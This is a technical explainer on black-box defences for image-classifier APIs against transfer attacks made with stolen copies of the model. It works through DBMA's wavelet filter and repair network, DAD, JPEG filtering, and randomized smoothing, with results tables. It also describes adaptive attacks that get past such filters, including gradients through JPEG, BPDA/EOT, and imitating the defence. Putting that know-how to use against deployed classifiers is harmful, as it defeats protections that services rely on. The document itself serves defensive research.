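A discrete wavelet transform rewrites an image as coarse coefficients, which record the brightness of small areas, and detail coefficients, which record differences within those areas. The simplest version, the Haar transform, works on blocks of 2×2 pixels. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the four coefficients are

- coarse: (a + b + c + d)/2
- left–right: (a − b + c − d)/2
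- top–bottom: (a + b − c − d)/2
- diagonal: (a − b − c + d)/2

The transform loses no information, because the same kind of sum turns the coefficients back into pixels. It is also orthonormal, so the squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the pixels. A coefficient's size is therefore a fair measure of how much it contributes to the picture.

Take a block with pixels 100, 104 / 98, 110 and a filter that keeps the coarse coefficient and only the largest of the three details:

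| Input | Pixels | Coefficients | Pixels after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 104 / 98, 110 | 206, −8, −2, 4 | 99, 107 / 99, 107 |
| ±3 checkerboard added | 97, 107 / 101, 107 | 206, −8, −2, −2 | 99, 107 / 99, 107 |
| ±8 checkerboard added | 108, 96 / 90, 118 | 206, −8, −2, 20 | 113, 93 / 93, 113 |
| 8 added to every pixel | 108, 112 / 106, 118 | 222, −8, −2, 4 | 107, 115 / 107, 115 |

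The weak checkerboard changes only the diagonal coefficient, from 4 to −2. The filter deletes that coefficient anyway, so the attack disappears completely.

The stronger checkerboard, which is still within a budget of 8/255, raises the diagonal coefficient to 20. The filter now keeps the attacker's pattern and deletes the true left–right difference of −8. The filtered block is further from the original than the attacked block, with a total squared error of 324 instead of 256.

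Adding 8 to every pixel changes only the coarse coefficient, which the filter does not alter. An attacker can exploit this by brightening some small areas of a picture and darkening others.

Keeping the largest details still makes sense, because a perturbation of at most 8 per pixel can change any of these coefficients by at most 16. A sharp edge between pixels of 20 and 220 has a coefficient of magnitude 200, so the attacker can change it by at most 8%, while small coefficients are much easier to overwrite.

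DBMA applies the transform, then applies it again to the resulting coarse coefficients, so each remaining coarse coefficient covers about 4×4 pixels. It uses Daubechies wavelets, a smoother family whose blocks overlap. The filter keeps all the coarse coefficients and the largest k% of the detail coefficients, sets the rest to zero, and inverts the transform. A 32×32 colour picture has roughly 192 coarse and 2,880 detail coefficients. With k = 16, the filter keeps about 460 detail coefficients along with all the coarse ones, which together make up about 21% of the total.

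### Choosing k with synthetic images

The defender has no labelled test set on which to try different values of k, so Nayak and colleagues use the target model's own answers as a reference. Let f(x) be the label that the target model gives to a synthetic image x, x′ an attacked version computed on the surrogate, and W_k the filter. They measure two rates:

C(k) = share of synthetic images for which f(W_k(x)) = f(x)

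A(k) = share of synthetic images for which f(W_k(x′)) = f(x)

Their sum, LCR(k) = C(k) + A(k), is the label consistency rate. The defender can calculate it without true labels, even for synthetic images that don't show a recognizable object.

As k grows, C(k) keeps rising because the filtered picture becomes more like the original. A(k) rises at first, then falls as the filter lets more of the perturbation through. Nayak and colleagues calculate the change LCR(k + 1) − LCR(k) for values of k up to 50 and choose the point where it levels off near zero. This gives k = 16 on CIFAR-10 and k = 20 on SVHN. Replacing the ResNet-18 surrogate with AlexNet or half-size AlexNet lowers k on CIFAR-10 only to 15.

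The algorithm in the supplement by Nayak and colleagues uses a different rule from the main text. It counts how often the label flips on attacked images and picks the k with the fewest flips, which is the same as maximising A(k) alone. At the peak of A(k), C(k) is still rising, so their sum has not yet levelled off. The main text's rule therefore tends to choose a larger k than the supplement's, which favours clean accuracy at the expense of robustness.

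Neither rule accounts for how common attacks are. A defender who expects few attacks could use the same measurements to maximise a weighted sum, such as 0.9·C(k) + 0.1·A(k).

The search is slow and expensive through an API. With 10,000 synthetic images and 50 values of k, the defender sends 500,000 filtered clean images, 500,000 filtered attacked images and 10,000 unfiltered ones, or 1.01 million queries. That costs about $1,010 at $1 per 1,000 images and takes five weeks at 20 queries a minute. The supplement's rule needs about half as many queries because it skips the filtered clean images.

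Most of this precision is unnecessary. Trying ten values of k on 1,000 images takes 21,000 queries, or about $21. The defender could also run the full search on the surrogate, which requires no queries, and check a few promising values on the target model. Once k is fixed, the filter adds no queries.

### What the filter achieves on its own

In the tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker used Black-Box Ripper to steal the filtered API, ran AutoAttack on the stolen copy with a budget of 8/255, and sent the results to the API. The target model was AlexNet. The table gives accuracy for two attackers, one with a half-size AlexNet as the stolen copy and one with a full AlexNet:

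| Detail coefficients kept | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, half-size AlexNet | Robust accuracy, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.8% | 21.4% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 50.2% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| 4% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 25.1% |
| 8% | 69.9% | 33.0% | 27.7% |
| 16% | 77.9% | 34.0% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 82.6% | 17.3% | 10.4% |
| No filter | 82.6% | 11.7% | 8.6% |

Removing the smaller half of the detail coefficients doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and it already blocks some attacks. Removing more helps up to a point, but eventually the image becomes too blurred for the model to recognise. With no detail coefficients, clean accuracy is 31.2%, and robust accuracy against the AlexNet attacker is 9.4%.

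The best k depends on the attacker. Keeping 16% (k = 16) gives the highest robust accuracy against the half-size AlexNet, but k = 8 is more than six points better against the full AlexNet. However, k = 8 also lowers clean accuracy by eight points, so if all errors are equally harmful, it is preferable to k = 16 against the full AlexNet only when more than about 56% of inputs are adversarial. Under the same assumption, k = 16 beats no filter against the full AlexNet once about 27% of inputs are adversarial. Few services face so many attacks, so these settings mainly suit services where a successful attack is especially harmful.

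PGD did more damage than AutoAttack. With k = 16, robust accuracy under PGD was 24.6% against the half-size AlexNet and 14.0% against AlexNet, compared with 34.0% and 21.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger test when it runs directly on the target model, but a perturbation that barely fools a stolen copy may not carry over to the original, so it makes sense to test a defense with both attacks.

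To check that size is a good basis for selection, Nayak and colleagues also tried keeping a random 16% of the detail coefficients, and then the smallest 16%. Clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to about 43% with the random coefficients and 31.3% with the smallest, and robust accuracy fell too. They attribute the poor result for the smallest coefficients to contamination by the attack. A simpler explanation is that the smallest coefficients contain hardly any of the picture, since clean accuracy is almost exactly the same with no detail coefficients at all.

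A Fourier filter, an older way to remove fine detail, splits the whole image into waves of different frequencies and deletes those above a cut-off called the radius. Nayak and colleagues used the same selection procedure to choose a radius of 11. Clean accuracy was 79.1%, slightly higher than with the wavelet filter, but robust accuracy was only 20.5% against the half-size AlexNet and 11.0% against AlexNet. A Fourier filter removes high frequencies everywhere, including from an animal's outline, while a wavelet filter can smooth the background and keep the outline sharp.

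Even at its best setting, the wavelet filter leaves about two thirds of attacked images misclassified. In one example from the supplement, the target model mistakes an attacked image of a cat for a dog, and still does so after filtering. The model classifies the image correctly once DBMA's repair network has processed the filtered version.

### JPEG, rounding and random distortion

A defender who lacks the resources to build a surrogate model can use a standard filter such as JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into 8×8 blocks, converts each block into frequency components and rounds their values, using larger rounding steps for higher frequencies. Lowering the quality setting makes the rounding coarser. Like the wavelet filter, JPEG compression removes weak details and keeps strong ones.

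Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixels themselves. With b bits, a pixel value x between 0 and 1 becomes

round((2^b − 1)·x) / (2^b − 1).

Rounding each pixel to three bits leaves eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. If an attacker adds 8 to a pixel, its rounded value stays the same about 78% of the time and jumps by about 36 the other 22%, so the average change across many pixels is still 8. If pixel values were evenly spread, the attack that lowered the simple cat classifier's score by 0.96 earlier would still lower it by about that much after rounding, give or take 0.03. Rounding mainly makes attacks harder to find by calculating gradients, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect.

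Random distortion is meant to stop the attacker from predicting what the model will receive. SIT (stochastic input transformation), which Amira Guesmi and colleagues published in 2021, applies random transformations while trying to keep the picture similar to the original. RDG (random distortion over grids), by Han Qiu and colleagues, drops some pixels and displaces others. Neither needs training data or access to the target model. Nayak and colleagues compared both with the wavelet filter, again using AutoAttack:

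| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, half-size AlexNet | Robust accuracy, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 82.6% | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SIT | 51.2% | 29.1% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10, RDG | 67.6% | 29.6% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wavelet filter | 77.9% | 34.0% | 21.3% |
| SVHN, no defence | 94.5% | 46.8% | 40.2% |
| SVHN, SIT | 68.7% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| SVHN, RDG | 92.7% | 58.4% | 53.8% |
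| SVHN, wavelet filter | 94.2% | 58.5% | 51.5% |

The wavelet filter's clearest advantage is in clean accuracy. Against the AlexNet attacker, RDG is slightly more robust on both datasets, and SIT is more robust on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, where the budget was 4/255, RDG lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. It also needs no surrogate, synthetic images or search for k, so it is a sensible baseline for any defender considering the wavelet filter. The paper's discussion puts RDG's gain on SVHN at 2 to 3 points, but the results table shows 10 to 14.

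### Recent retests of simple filters

Newer tests show that a filter's performance varies greatly with the target model. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tried simple filters on ResNet-50 and on two compact models designed for cameras and phones, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. They attacked 500 images that all three models had classified correctly, using FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. They did not adapt the attack to the filters.

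At the smallest budget, the filters restored the correct answer for the following shares of attacked images:

| Filter | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction, 4 bits | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The budget was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about an eighth of one step on the 0–255 scale, so saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file should round most of the change away. At larger budgets, every filter restored less than 9% of images for MobileNetV2.

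The filters also reduced accuracy on clean images. On EfficientNetB0, JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered it from 100% to 80.4%, and four-bit rounding lowered it to 57.0%. Some drop was inevitable because the test included only images that the models already classified correctly. Even so, four-bit rounding was worse than using no defence, since it made 43% of the correct answers wrong and corrected only 0.2% of the wrong ones. Mukta and colleagues attribute the poor results to the design of the compact models, which filter each internal feature channel separately before combining them. Three models are too few to establish the cause, but they are enough to show that a defender should test a filter on the model it will protect.

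Attackers who adapt to a filter do much better. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rounding step in JPEG with a smooth approximation to calculate gradients through JPEG. Under this attack, ResNet-50 with JPEG in front was 5.2% accurate at a budget of 4/255 and 0.2% accurate at 8/255 on 50,000 everyday photographs from the ImageNet benchmark.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, obtained similar results on four ImageNet classifiers at 4/255. Attacks using BPDA and EOT reduced accuracy with JPEG to 0% on every model. BaRT, which applies a random series of blurs, noise and colour shifts, kept between 0% and 11%. Guesmi, who also led the work on SIT, now argues with Shafique that adding randomness is not enough. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients through two random versions of a filter, their agreement is

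Γ = (g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖))²,

which is 1 when they point along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Under ordinary random transformations, the gradients still agree enough for an attacker to average them into a useful direction.

Guesmi and Shafique train four small filters whose gradients differ. With these filters, ResNet-v2 kept 50% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT. Training them requires labelled images and gradients from the target model, so an API customer would have to use synthetic images and a surrogate model instead, which Guesmi and Shafique did not test.

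In both tests, the attacker had the target model's weights, which an outsider lacks. The near-zero figures are therefore a worst case, and the SIT and RDG results above are closer to what an attacker with a stolen copy could achieve. Filters also sometimes keep part of their protection against an attacker who accounts for them. In *DRIFT* (2026), an unrelated paper on attacking robot-control models, taking JPEG into account raised the attacker's success rate from 2% to only 28.7%. But in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where the attacker had also tampered with part of the model, success returned to at least 82.5% with JPEG and about 99% with bit-depth reduction.

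Filters that replace lost detail defend better than those that only delete it. Räber and colleagues also tested compression models that can generate plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree. Turning up texture generation in one of these models, MRIC, raised accuracy from 26.7% to 39.0% at 4/255 and from 12.2% to 21.1% at 8/255. Such models need training images, but none from the target model's training set.

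### Choosing a filter for each image

All these filters also process harmless inputs. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) try to avoid this in *DAD* by detecting adversarial examples first and filtering only those, with a separate Fourier radius for each image.

The detector is a small network that takes a classifier's logits as input. It was first trained to separate clean inputs from PGD-attacked ones, using a classifier built for an unrelated dataset, Tiny ImageNet. It was then adapted to the target model using unlabelled test inputs, both clean and attacked. The adaptation rewards confident decisions on each input but also pushes the overall split between "clean" and "adversarial" towards half and half.

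That last step suits a benchmark with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If only one input in a thousand is adversarial, the step could make the detector flag many clean ones. A service would have to add attacked images to the adaptation data or weaken this part of the training.

When the detector flags an image, DAD chooses the radius as follows:

1. Record the target model's label for the flagged image.
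2. Filter the image with a radius of 2, which leaves only the broadest shapes.
3. Measure the similarity between the filtered and unfiltered images with SSIM, a standard score that is 1 for identical images.
4. Classify the filtered image ten times with dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and find the share of runs that return the label from step 1.
5. If the similarity is greater than that share, accept this radius, increase it by 2 and repeat, up to 16. Otherwise, stop and use the last accepted radius.

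Suppose that at radius 8 the similarity is 0.80 and three of the ten runs (0.3) return the original label. DAD accepts the radius because 0.80 is greater than 0.3. If all ten runs return the original label at radius 10, the perturbation has probably come back, so DAD uses radius 8.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 target model, DAD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.07% to 93.05%. The detector caught 91.4% of attacked images and wrongly flagged almost no clean ones. Clean accuracy fell further in tests with other attacks, to 89.0% with PGD and 85.5% with IFGSM, a similar iterative attack, because the detector wrongly flagged more clean images.

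Correction is a bigger limitation than detection, since accuracy under AutoAttack would be only 40.25% even with a perfect detector. A random radius gave 24.8% and a fixed radius of 4 gave 22.4%, so choosing a radius for each image seems to help. But 4 was just the radius DAD chose most often across datasets, and a better fixed value might narrow the gap. On MNIST, the fixed radius did better, with 48.8% against 45.8%.

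These figures are not directly comparable with DBMA's. DAD's attacker had the target model's weights but attacked it without the detector and filter, while DBMA's attacker had no weights but stole the whole defended API.

### Using DAD through an API

DAD does not change the target model's weights, but the DAD paper acknowledges that the method is "not strictly a black-box defense" because its detector needs logits. An API that returns probabilities is nearly as good, because the defender can recover the logits from them, as DFME does, but an API that returns only labels is not enough. Training the detector does not require gradients from the target model. Making attacked images for the adaptation step does, so the defender would have to make them on a surrogate model.

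Dropout is a greater obstacle because an API customer cannot switch it on. Without it, all ten runs give the same answer, and the procedure just chooses the last radius before the original label returns. This simpler version needs only labels and at most eight extra queries per flagged image, instead of 80, but nobody has reported how accurate it is.

The procedure also makes false alarms harmful. Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2023) point out in *DAD++* that it looks for a radius at which the label changes. This helps if the original label was wrong, but a clean image's label is usually right, so changing it tends to produce an error.

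DAD++ therefore takes the detector's confidence into account. It sets a minimum radius equal to the image width times the estimated probability that the image is clean, then uses the larger of this minimum and DAD's radius. For an image 32 pixels wide that is 90% likely to be clean, the minimum is about 28, which leaves the picture almost unchanged. At 10%, the minimum is about 3, so DAD++ usually uses DAD's radius.

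The benefit is clearest on harder datasets. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the target model's clean accuracy was 75.3%. In the AutoAttack test, it fell to 67.2% with DAD but only to 73.3% with DAD++, while robust accuracy was almost the same, at 33.4% and 32.8%. DAD++ also worked on uneven mixtures of clean and attacked images, though the ratio never exceeded two to one in either direction. On CUB with twice as many clean images as attacked ones, however, clean accuracy fell from 74.0% to 67.4% under AutoAttack.

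Through an API, DAD++ would need more queries than DAD because it runs the radius search on every image. With dropout, the search would add up to 80 queries for an image 32 pixels wide and up to 560 for one 224 pixels wide, since the largest radius is half the image width. The defender could skip the search for images that the detector rates as almost certainly clean, because the minimum radius would override the result anyway.

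## Training a network to repair filtered images

The wavelet filter removes fine detail that the target model needs, and it still lets through any perturbation strong enough to survive the selection or broad enough to appear in the coarse coefficients. DBMA therefore adds a repair network R, which processes the filtered image before it reaches the target model f. The defended API computes f(R(W(x))), where W is the filter.

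The repair network is a U-Net, a design that Olaf Ronneberger and others introduced in 2015 for medical images. Five layers each halve the image's width and height, reducing it from 32×32 pixels to 1×1, while the number of channels grows from 3 to 512. Five more layers enlarge the result back to 32×32. Skip connections copy the intermediate results to the enlarging layers, so the network can use both the overall content of the picture and the positions of its edges.

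### Training through the frozen surrogate

The training data are the synthetic images from the model-stealing step, and the surrogate S provides the gradients. Nayak and colleagues train the network as follows:

1. Attack each synthetic image x on the surrogate to get an attacked version x′.
2. Filter both images.
3. Pass both through the repair network, giving x̂ = R(W(x)) and x̂′ = R(W(x′)).
4. Give the repaired images to the surrogate, compute the loss, and adjust the weights of R to reduce it.

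Steps 3 and 4 repeat for 300 passes through the data and require no queries. The surrogate's weights stay frozen because training could otherwise lower the loss by changing the surrogate, which would not help the target model.

The attacked images don't change during training either. DBMA computes them once, on a surrogate with no filter or repair network in front of it, whereas adversarial training recomputes its attacks as the weights change. The repair network is therefore never trained on a perturbation designed to get past it.

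### The three losses

The training loss is

L = −CS(S(x̂), S(x)) + KL(p(x̂′), p(x̂)) + ‖x̂ − x‖₁ + ‖x̂′ − x‖₁,

where S(·) stands for the surrogate's logits and p(·) for its probabilities. The ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixel values.

CS is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. This term keeps clean images recognisable by rewarding the network when the surrogate responds to the repaired image as it did to the original. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so the logits (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) have a similarity of 1, even though the first give the top class a probability of 94% and the second 99.7%.

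The KL term penalises any difference between the surrogate's probabilities for the repaired attacked image and for the repaired clean one, so that the attack doesn't change the answer. Training can reduce that difference by improving the attacked image or by making the clean one worse, and a network that turned every input into the same grey square would reduce the term to zero.

The pixel distance rules out the grey square by keeping both repaired images close to the original. It should also make the network less likely to draw patterns that work on the surrogate but not on the target model.

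All the terms in the loss have a weight of 1, but the paper doesn't specify whether the pixel distance is a sum or an average over the 3,072 values. This matters for reimplementing the method, because an average error of 0.05 per value adds 0.05 to the loss if the distance is an average and about 154 if it is a sum. An average is more likely, since a sum would far outweigh the other terms.

### What each loss contributes

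Nayak and colleagues trained the network with every combination of losses. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet as the target model, ResNet-18 as the defender's surrogate and two sizes of stolen copy for the attacker:

| Losses | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, half-size AlexNet | AutoAttack, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only, no repair network | 77.9% | 34.0% | 21.3% |
| Cosine | 79.0% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
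| Pixel | 78.9% | 35.5% | 23.8% |
| KL | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Cosine + pixel | 79.8% | 34.6% | 23.6% |
| Cosine + KL | 62.1% | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| KL + pixel | 65.9% | 46.1% | 38.3% |
| All three | 73.8% | 50.6% | 40.6% |

With the KL term alone, accuracy is about chance level for ten classes, which is consistent with the network having learned something like the grey square.

The network's stated purpose is to restore detail that the filter removed, and the cosine and pixel terms together recover some of it. This raises clean accuracy by almost two points compared with the filter alone but barely changes robust accuracy, so it does little to stop attacks.

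Most of the protection comes from the KL term. Adding it to the other two loss terms raises robust accuracy by 16 to 17 points and lowers clean accuracy by six. The pixel term also uses attacked images but has little effect on robustness, so training on them is not enough by itself. The loss has to penalise changes in the surrogate's output. DBMA resembles adversarial training in this respect, but it trains a network in front of the model instead of the model itself.

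### Results for the complete defence

The main tests use the same attackers as the filter tests, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. PGD takes 20 steps of 2/255. Each cell gives accuracy without a defence and then with DBMA:

| Dataset and attacker's copy | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, half-size AlexNet | 82.6% → 73.8% | 4.5% → 42.7% | 11.7% → 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 82.6% → 73.8% | 2.2% → 31.7% | 8.6% → 40.6% |
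| SVHN, half-size AlexNet | 94.5% → 90.9% | 44.2% → 68.6% | 46.8% → 71.7% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 94.5% → 90.9% | 38.2% → 63.1% | 40.2% → 66.2% |

Based on the AutoAttack results, and if all errors are equally harmful, DBMA is better than no defence once about 18% to 22% of inputs are adversarial on CIFAR-10, or 12% to 13% on SVHN. For the filter alone, the threshold against the AlexNet attacker on CIFAR-10 was about 27%.

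DBMA is also more robust than both random-distortion methods, SIT and RDG. Under AutoAttack, it leads them by 14 to 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 to 21 points on SVHN, although RDG has slightly higher clean accuracy on SVHN.

In their discussion, Nayak and colleagues misstate SIT's results as well as RDG's. They write that SIT lowers clean accuracy on SVHN by 2 to 3 points, but the results table shows a fall of almost 26 points.

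The supplement repeats the CIFAR-10 test with a larger target model, ResNet-34, whose clean accuracy is 95.66%. With ResNet-18 as the defender's surrogate and AlexNet as the attacker's copy, DBMA raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.85% to 56.65%, while clean accuracy fell to 88.40%. With the two architectures swapped, accuracy rose only from 11.82% to 25.11% under AutoAttack and from 1.23% to 17.33% under PGD, while clean accuracy fell to 87.06%. In this case, DBMA is worthwhile only if more than about 39% of inputs are adversarial, again assuming that all errors are equally harmful.

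### The filter and the network separately

Nayak and colleagues also tested each component without the other on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, half-size AlexNet | AutoAttack, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Filter | 77.9% | 34.0% | 21.3% |
| Repair network | 77.0% | 37.2% | 22.4% |
| Both | 73.8% | 50.6% | 40.6% |

The repair network alone is slightly more robust than the filter alone and does not require a search for k. But the combination is much better than either, especially against the AlexNet attacker.

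The repair network does not make up for a poor filter. With the Fourier filter, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 35.5% and 24.6% against the two attackers, though its clean accuracy was almost the same as DBMA's.

The choice of k matters less with the repair network. With the filter alone, keeping 8% of the detail coefficients is more than six points better against the AlexNet attacker than keeping 16%. With the repair network, the difference shrinks to half a point (41.1% against 40.6%), and k = 16 has the higher clean accuracy by more than three points. When the filter deletes little, however, the repair network lowers clean accuracy, from 82.6% to 75.2% at k = 50.

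In these tests, robust accuracy against the AlexNet attacker is 40.5% at k = 2, 38.3% at k = 4 and 41.1% at k = 8. The dip at k = 4 has no obvious cause and may come from chance differences between training runs. The paper reports one figure per setting and no error bars, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence of a real effect.

The type of wavelet makes no clear difference. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6% with Daubechies wavelets, 51.1% with biorthogonal wavelets and 51.9% with coiflets, and clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The commands that Nayak and colleagues published for SVHN use the simplest Daubechies wavelet, the Haar wavelet.

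### How the attacker's copy changes the result

The main text treats an AlexNet-type copy as a hard test because it resembles the target model. The supplement shows that a ResNet-18 copy is harder still. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and then under PGD:

| Defender's surrogate | Attacker: half-size AlexNet | Attacker: AlexNet | Attacker: ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
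| Half-size AlexNet | 47.8% / 39.3% | 35.4% / 27.6% | 26.8% / 19.1% |
| AlexNet | 48.5% / 39.6% | 36.9% / 28.6% | 28.4% / 20.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.6% / 42.7% | 40.6% / 31.7% | 29.5% / 21.9% |

Robust accuracy falls by about 20 points when the attacker switches from the half-size AlexNet to ResNet-18, but rises by only about three to five points when the defender makes the same switch.

Nayak and colleagues advise the defender to use a surrogate with more capacity than the attacker's. But the defender has to choose first and can't know what the attacker will train. ResNet-18 is also small by current standards, and anyone with the resources to steal the model could easily train one. A defender considering DBMA should therefore plan with the 21.93% it achieves under PGD from a ResNet-18 copy, rather than the 50.63% under AutoAttack from a half-size AlexNet copy. The supplement gives no undefended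 figure for the ResNet-18 attacker against an AlexNet target, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of transfer attacks in real computer-vision settings, found that attacks do not steadily improve or weaken as the surrogate gets deeper. It therefore makes sense to test surrogates of several sizes and designs.

Robust accuracy also depended on how the attacker stole the model. With an AlexNet copy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.0% when the attacker used DFME, 40.6% with Black-Box Ripper and 32.6% with DFMS-HL. Under PGD, the figures were 42.5%, 31.7% and 24.9%. DFMS-HL needs only the top label, so hiding the scores would not have stopped the most effective of the three methods.

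Using the attacker's method does not help the defender much either. Against a half-size AlexNet copy made with DFMS-HL, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.1% when the defender used Black-Box Ripper and 40.6% when the defender also used DFMS-HL. The supplement does not test a ResNet-18 copy made with DFMS-HL, which might be stronger than any of the attackers it tests.

### Why AutoAttack looks weaker than PGD

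As with the filter alone, the model classified more images correctly under AutoAttack than under PGD in every test of the complete defence. This also happened without a defence, so the main reason must be how the perturbations transfer rather than anything DBMA does to them.

AutoAttack is meant to establish whether a model can be fooled at all within the budget, so a narrow success counts as much as a clear one. One of its four attacks looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Another is a version of PGD with its own loss, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define in its basic form as

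DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive when another class has a larger logit than the correct one. Croce and Hein describe it as "biased towards changing the decision".

Suppose the stolen copy outputs logits of 5.1 for dog, 5.0 for cat and 1.0 for frog on an attacked picture of a cat. The loss is 0.1/4.1, or about 0.02, and the attack has succeeded against the copy. But if the real API rates "cat" slightly higher than the copy does, it will label the picture correctly.

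Ordinary PGD tries to maximize cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. In the example, the copy gives "cat" a probability of 47%, for a loss of 0.75. If the attack continues until that probability is 1%, the loss rises to 4.6. PGD therefore tends to push images well past the copy's boundary, which makes them more likely to cross the original's boundary too, even if the two boundaries differ.

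Earlier experiments support this explanation. *TREND* (2020) found that PGD's examples transferred better than those from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tend to stop as soon as they fool the model. Raising the Carlini–Wagner attack's target confidence improved transfer but required larger perturbations.

It may not be the whole explanation, because another component of AutoAttack also uses cross-entropy. The result could also depend on which perturbation the software returns when several succeed, a possibility the DBMA paper does not discuss.

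*Adversarial Example Games* (2020) found that AutoAttack's two versions of PGD transferred to other models less effectively than attacks designed to transfer, even with ten times their usual number of steps. DBMA's robust accuracy against such an attack could therefore be lower than any of the figures above.

### Gaps in the evaluation

In these tests, the attacker tries to copy the whole defended API, which is more realistic than attacking the target model as if it had no defence. But the attacker learns about the defence only from the API's answers and uses an ordinary classifier to imitate both the model and the defence.

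Since DBMA and its code are public, an informed attacker could also place the real wavelet filter and a repair network of their own in front of the stolen classifier, then calculate gradients through all three. The filter would do little to prevent this, because it passes on the gradient for every coefficient it keeps. The attacker could then concentrate on the broad changes and strong details that the filter lets through. Nayak and colleagues did not test such an attack, and the repair network's training, which uses a fixed set of perturbations, does not prepare it for one.

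Recent results for other defences suggest that attackers benefit from imitating the defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computed PGD attacks through a stand-in purifier with only three denoising steps, at a budget of 4/255. The resulting images also fooled other, more elaborate purifiers, and the attack outperformed four attacks designed for diffusion-based purifiers. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that a defence combining several models can do well against AutoAttack but worse against black-box attacks whose surrogates resemble its components.

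The DBMA tests also include no query attack on the API. AutoAttack includes the query-based Square Attack, but here it queries the stolen copy, and the API receives only the finished image. *ADBM* (2024) tested a different defence, a diffusion-based purifier, against three query attacks, two of them with 5,000 search steps, and found that they hardly lowered its accuracy. DBMA might not do as well, because its filter and repair network always produce the same output for the same image, while diffusion-based purifiers usually add random noise, which makes the answers less informative to an attacker.

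In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a later defence that also relies on queries. They trained a surrogate with up to 20 million queries and protected it with random noise. They tested the defence with Square Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack and acknowledged that it performed poorly under an ℓ∞ limit. This gives some cause for concern because the DBMA tests used the same kind of limit. Their comparison includes ZO-AE-DS but not DBMA, so it does not show whether their defence or DBMA would hold up better.

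In the published code, the attacker and the defender also share a generator. This is a fair way to give both sides the same resources, but a real attacker may have better ones. Someone attacking a service that labels everyday photographs can collect as many suitable pictures as they like, and would probably get a more faithful copy of its model than the generator allows.

All the tests use 32×32-pixel images, and the repair network's design suits that size. The network halves the image's width and height five times, reducing it to a single point, so the innermost layer draws on the whole image. The same layers would reduce a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid, in which each point would draw on an area of at most 94×94 pixels, less than a fifth of the image. A version for larger images would probably need more layers and larger synthetic training images.

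Finally, a defender has to decide which saved version, or checkpoint, of the network to deploy. The commands that Nayak and colleagues published for SVHN set up 300 epochs of training but load checkpoint 15, without explanation. If that number refers to the epoch, the tested network had completed only a twentieth of the planned training. Researchers can use labelled test images to pick the best checkpoint, but a defender without such images would have to compare checkpoints on synthetic ones, for example by counting how often the target model gives a repaired image its original label.

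## Adding a denoiser that gives a certified guarantee

DBMA's robust accuracy varies with the attack, and a stronger attack than those tested could lower it further. A certified defence guarantees a minimum robust accuracy by providing a proof for each image that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

Randomized smoothing is a certified defense that suits APIs because it needs only the target model's labels and works with any architecture. However, its guarantee covers only small perturbations, and each prediction takes a hundred or more queries.

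### How randomized smoothing works

The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, sends them all to the target model f and returns the most common label. The smoothed model g is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + δ) = c) is highest, with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here N(0, σ²I) is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added independently to every number in the image. With σ = 0.25, a pixel value typically changes by about 64 steps on the 0–255 scale, which makes the picture very grainy.

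Suppose the most common label has a probability p of more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation can then change g's answer if its ℓ2 size is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

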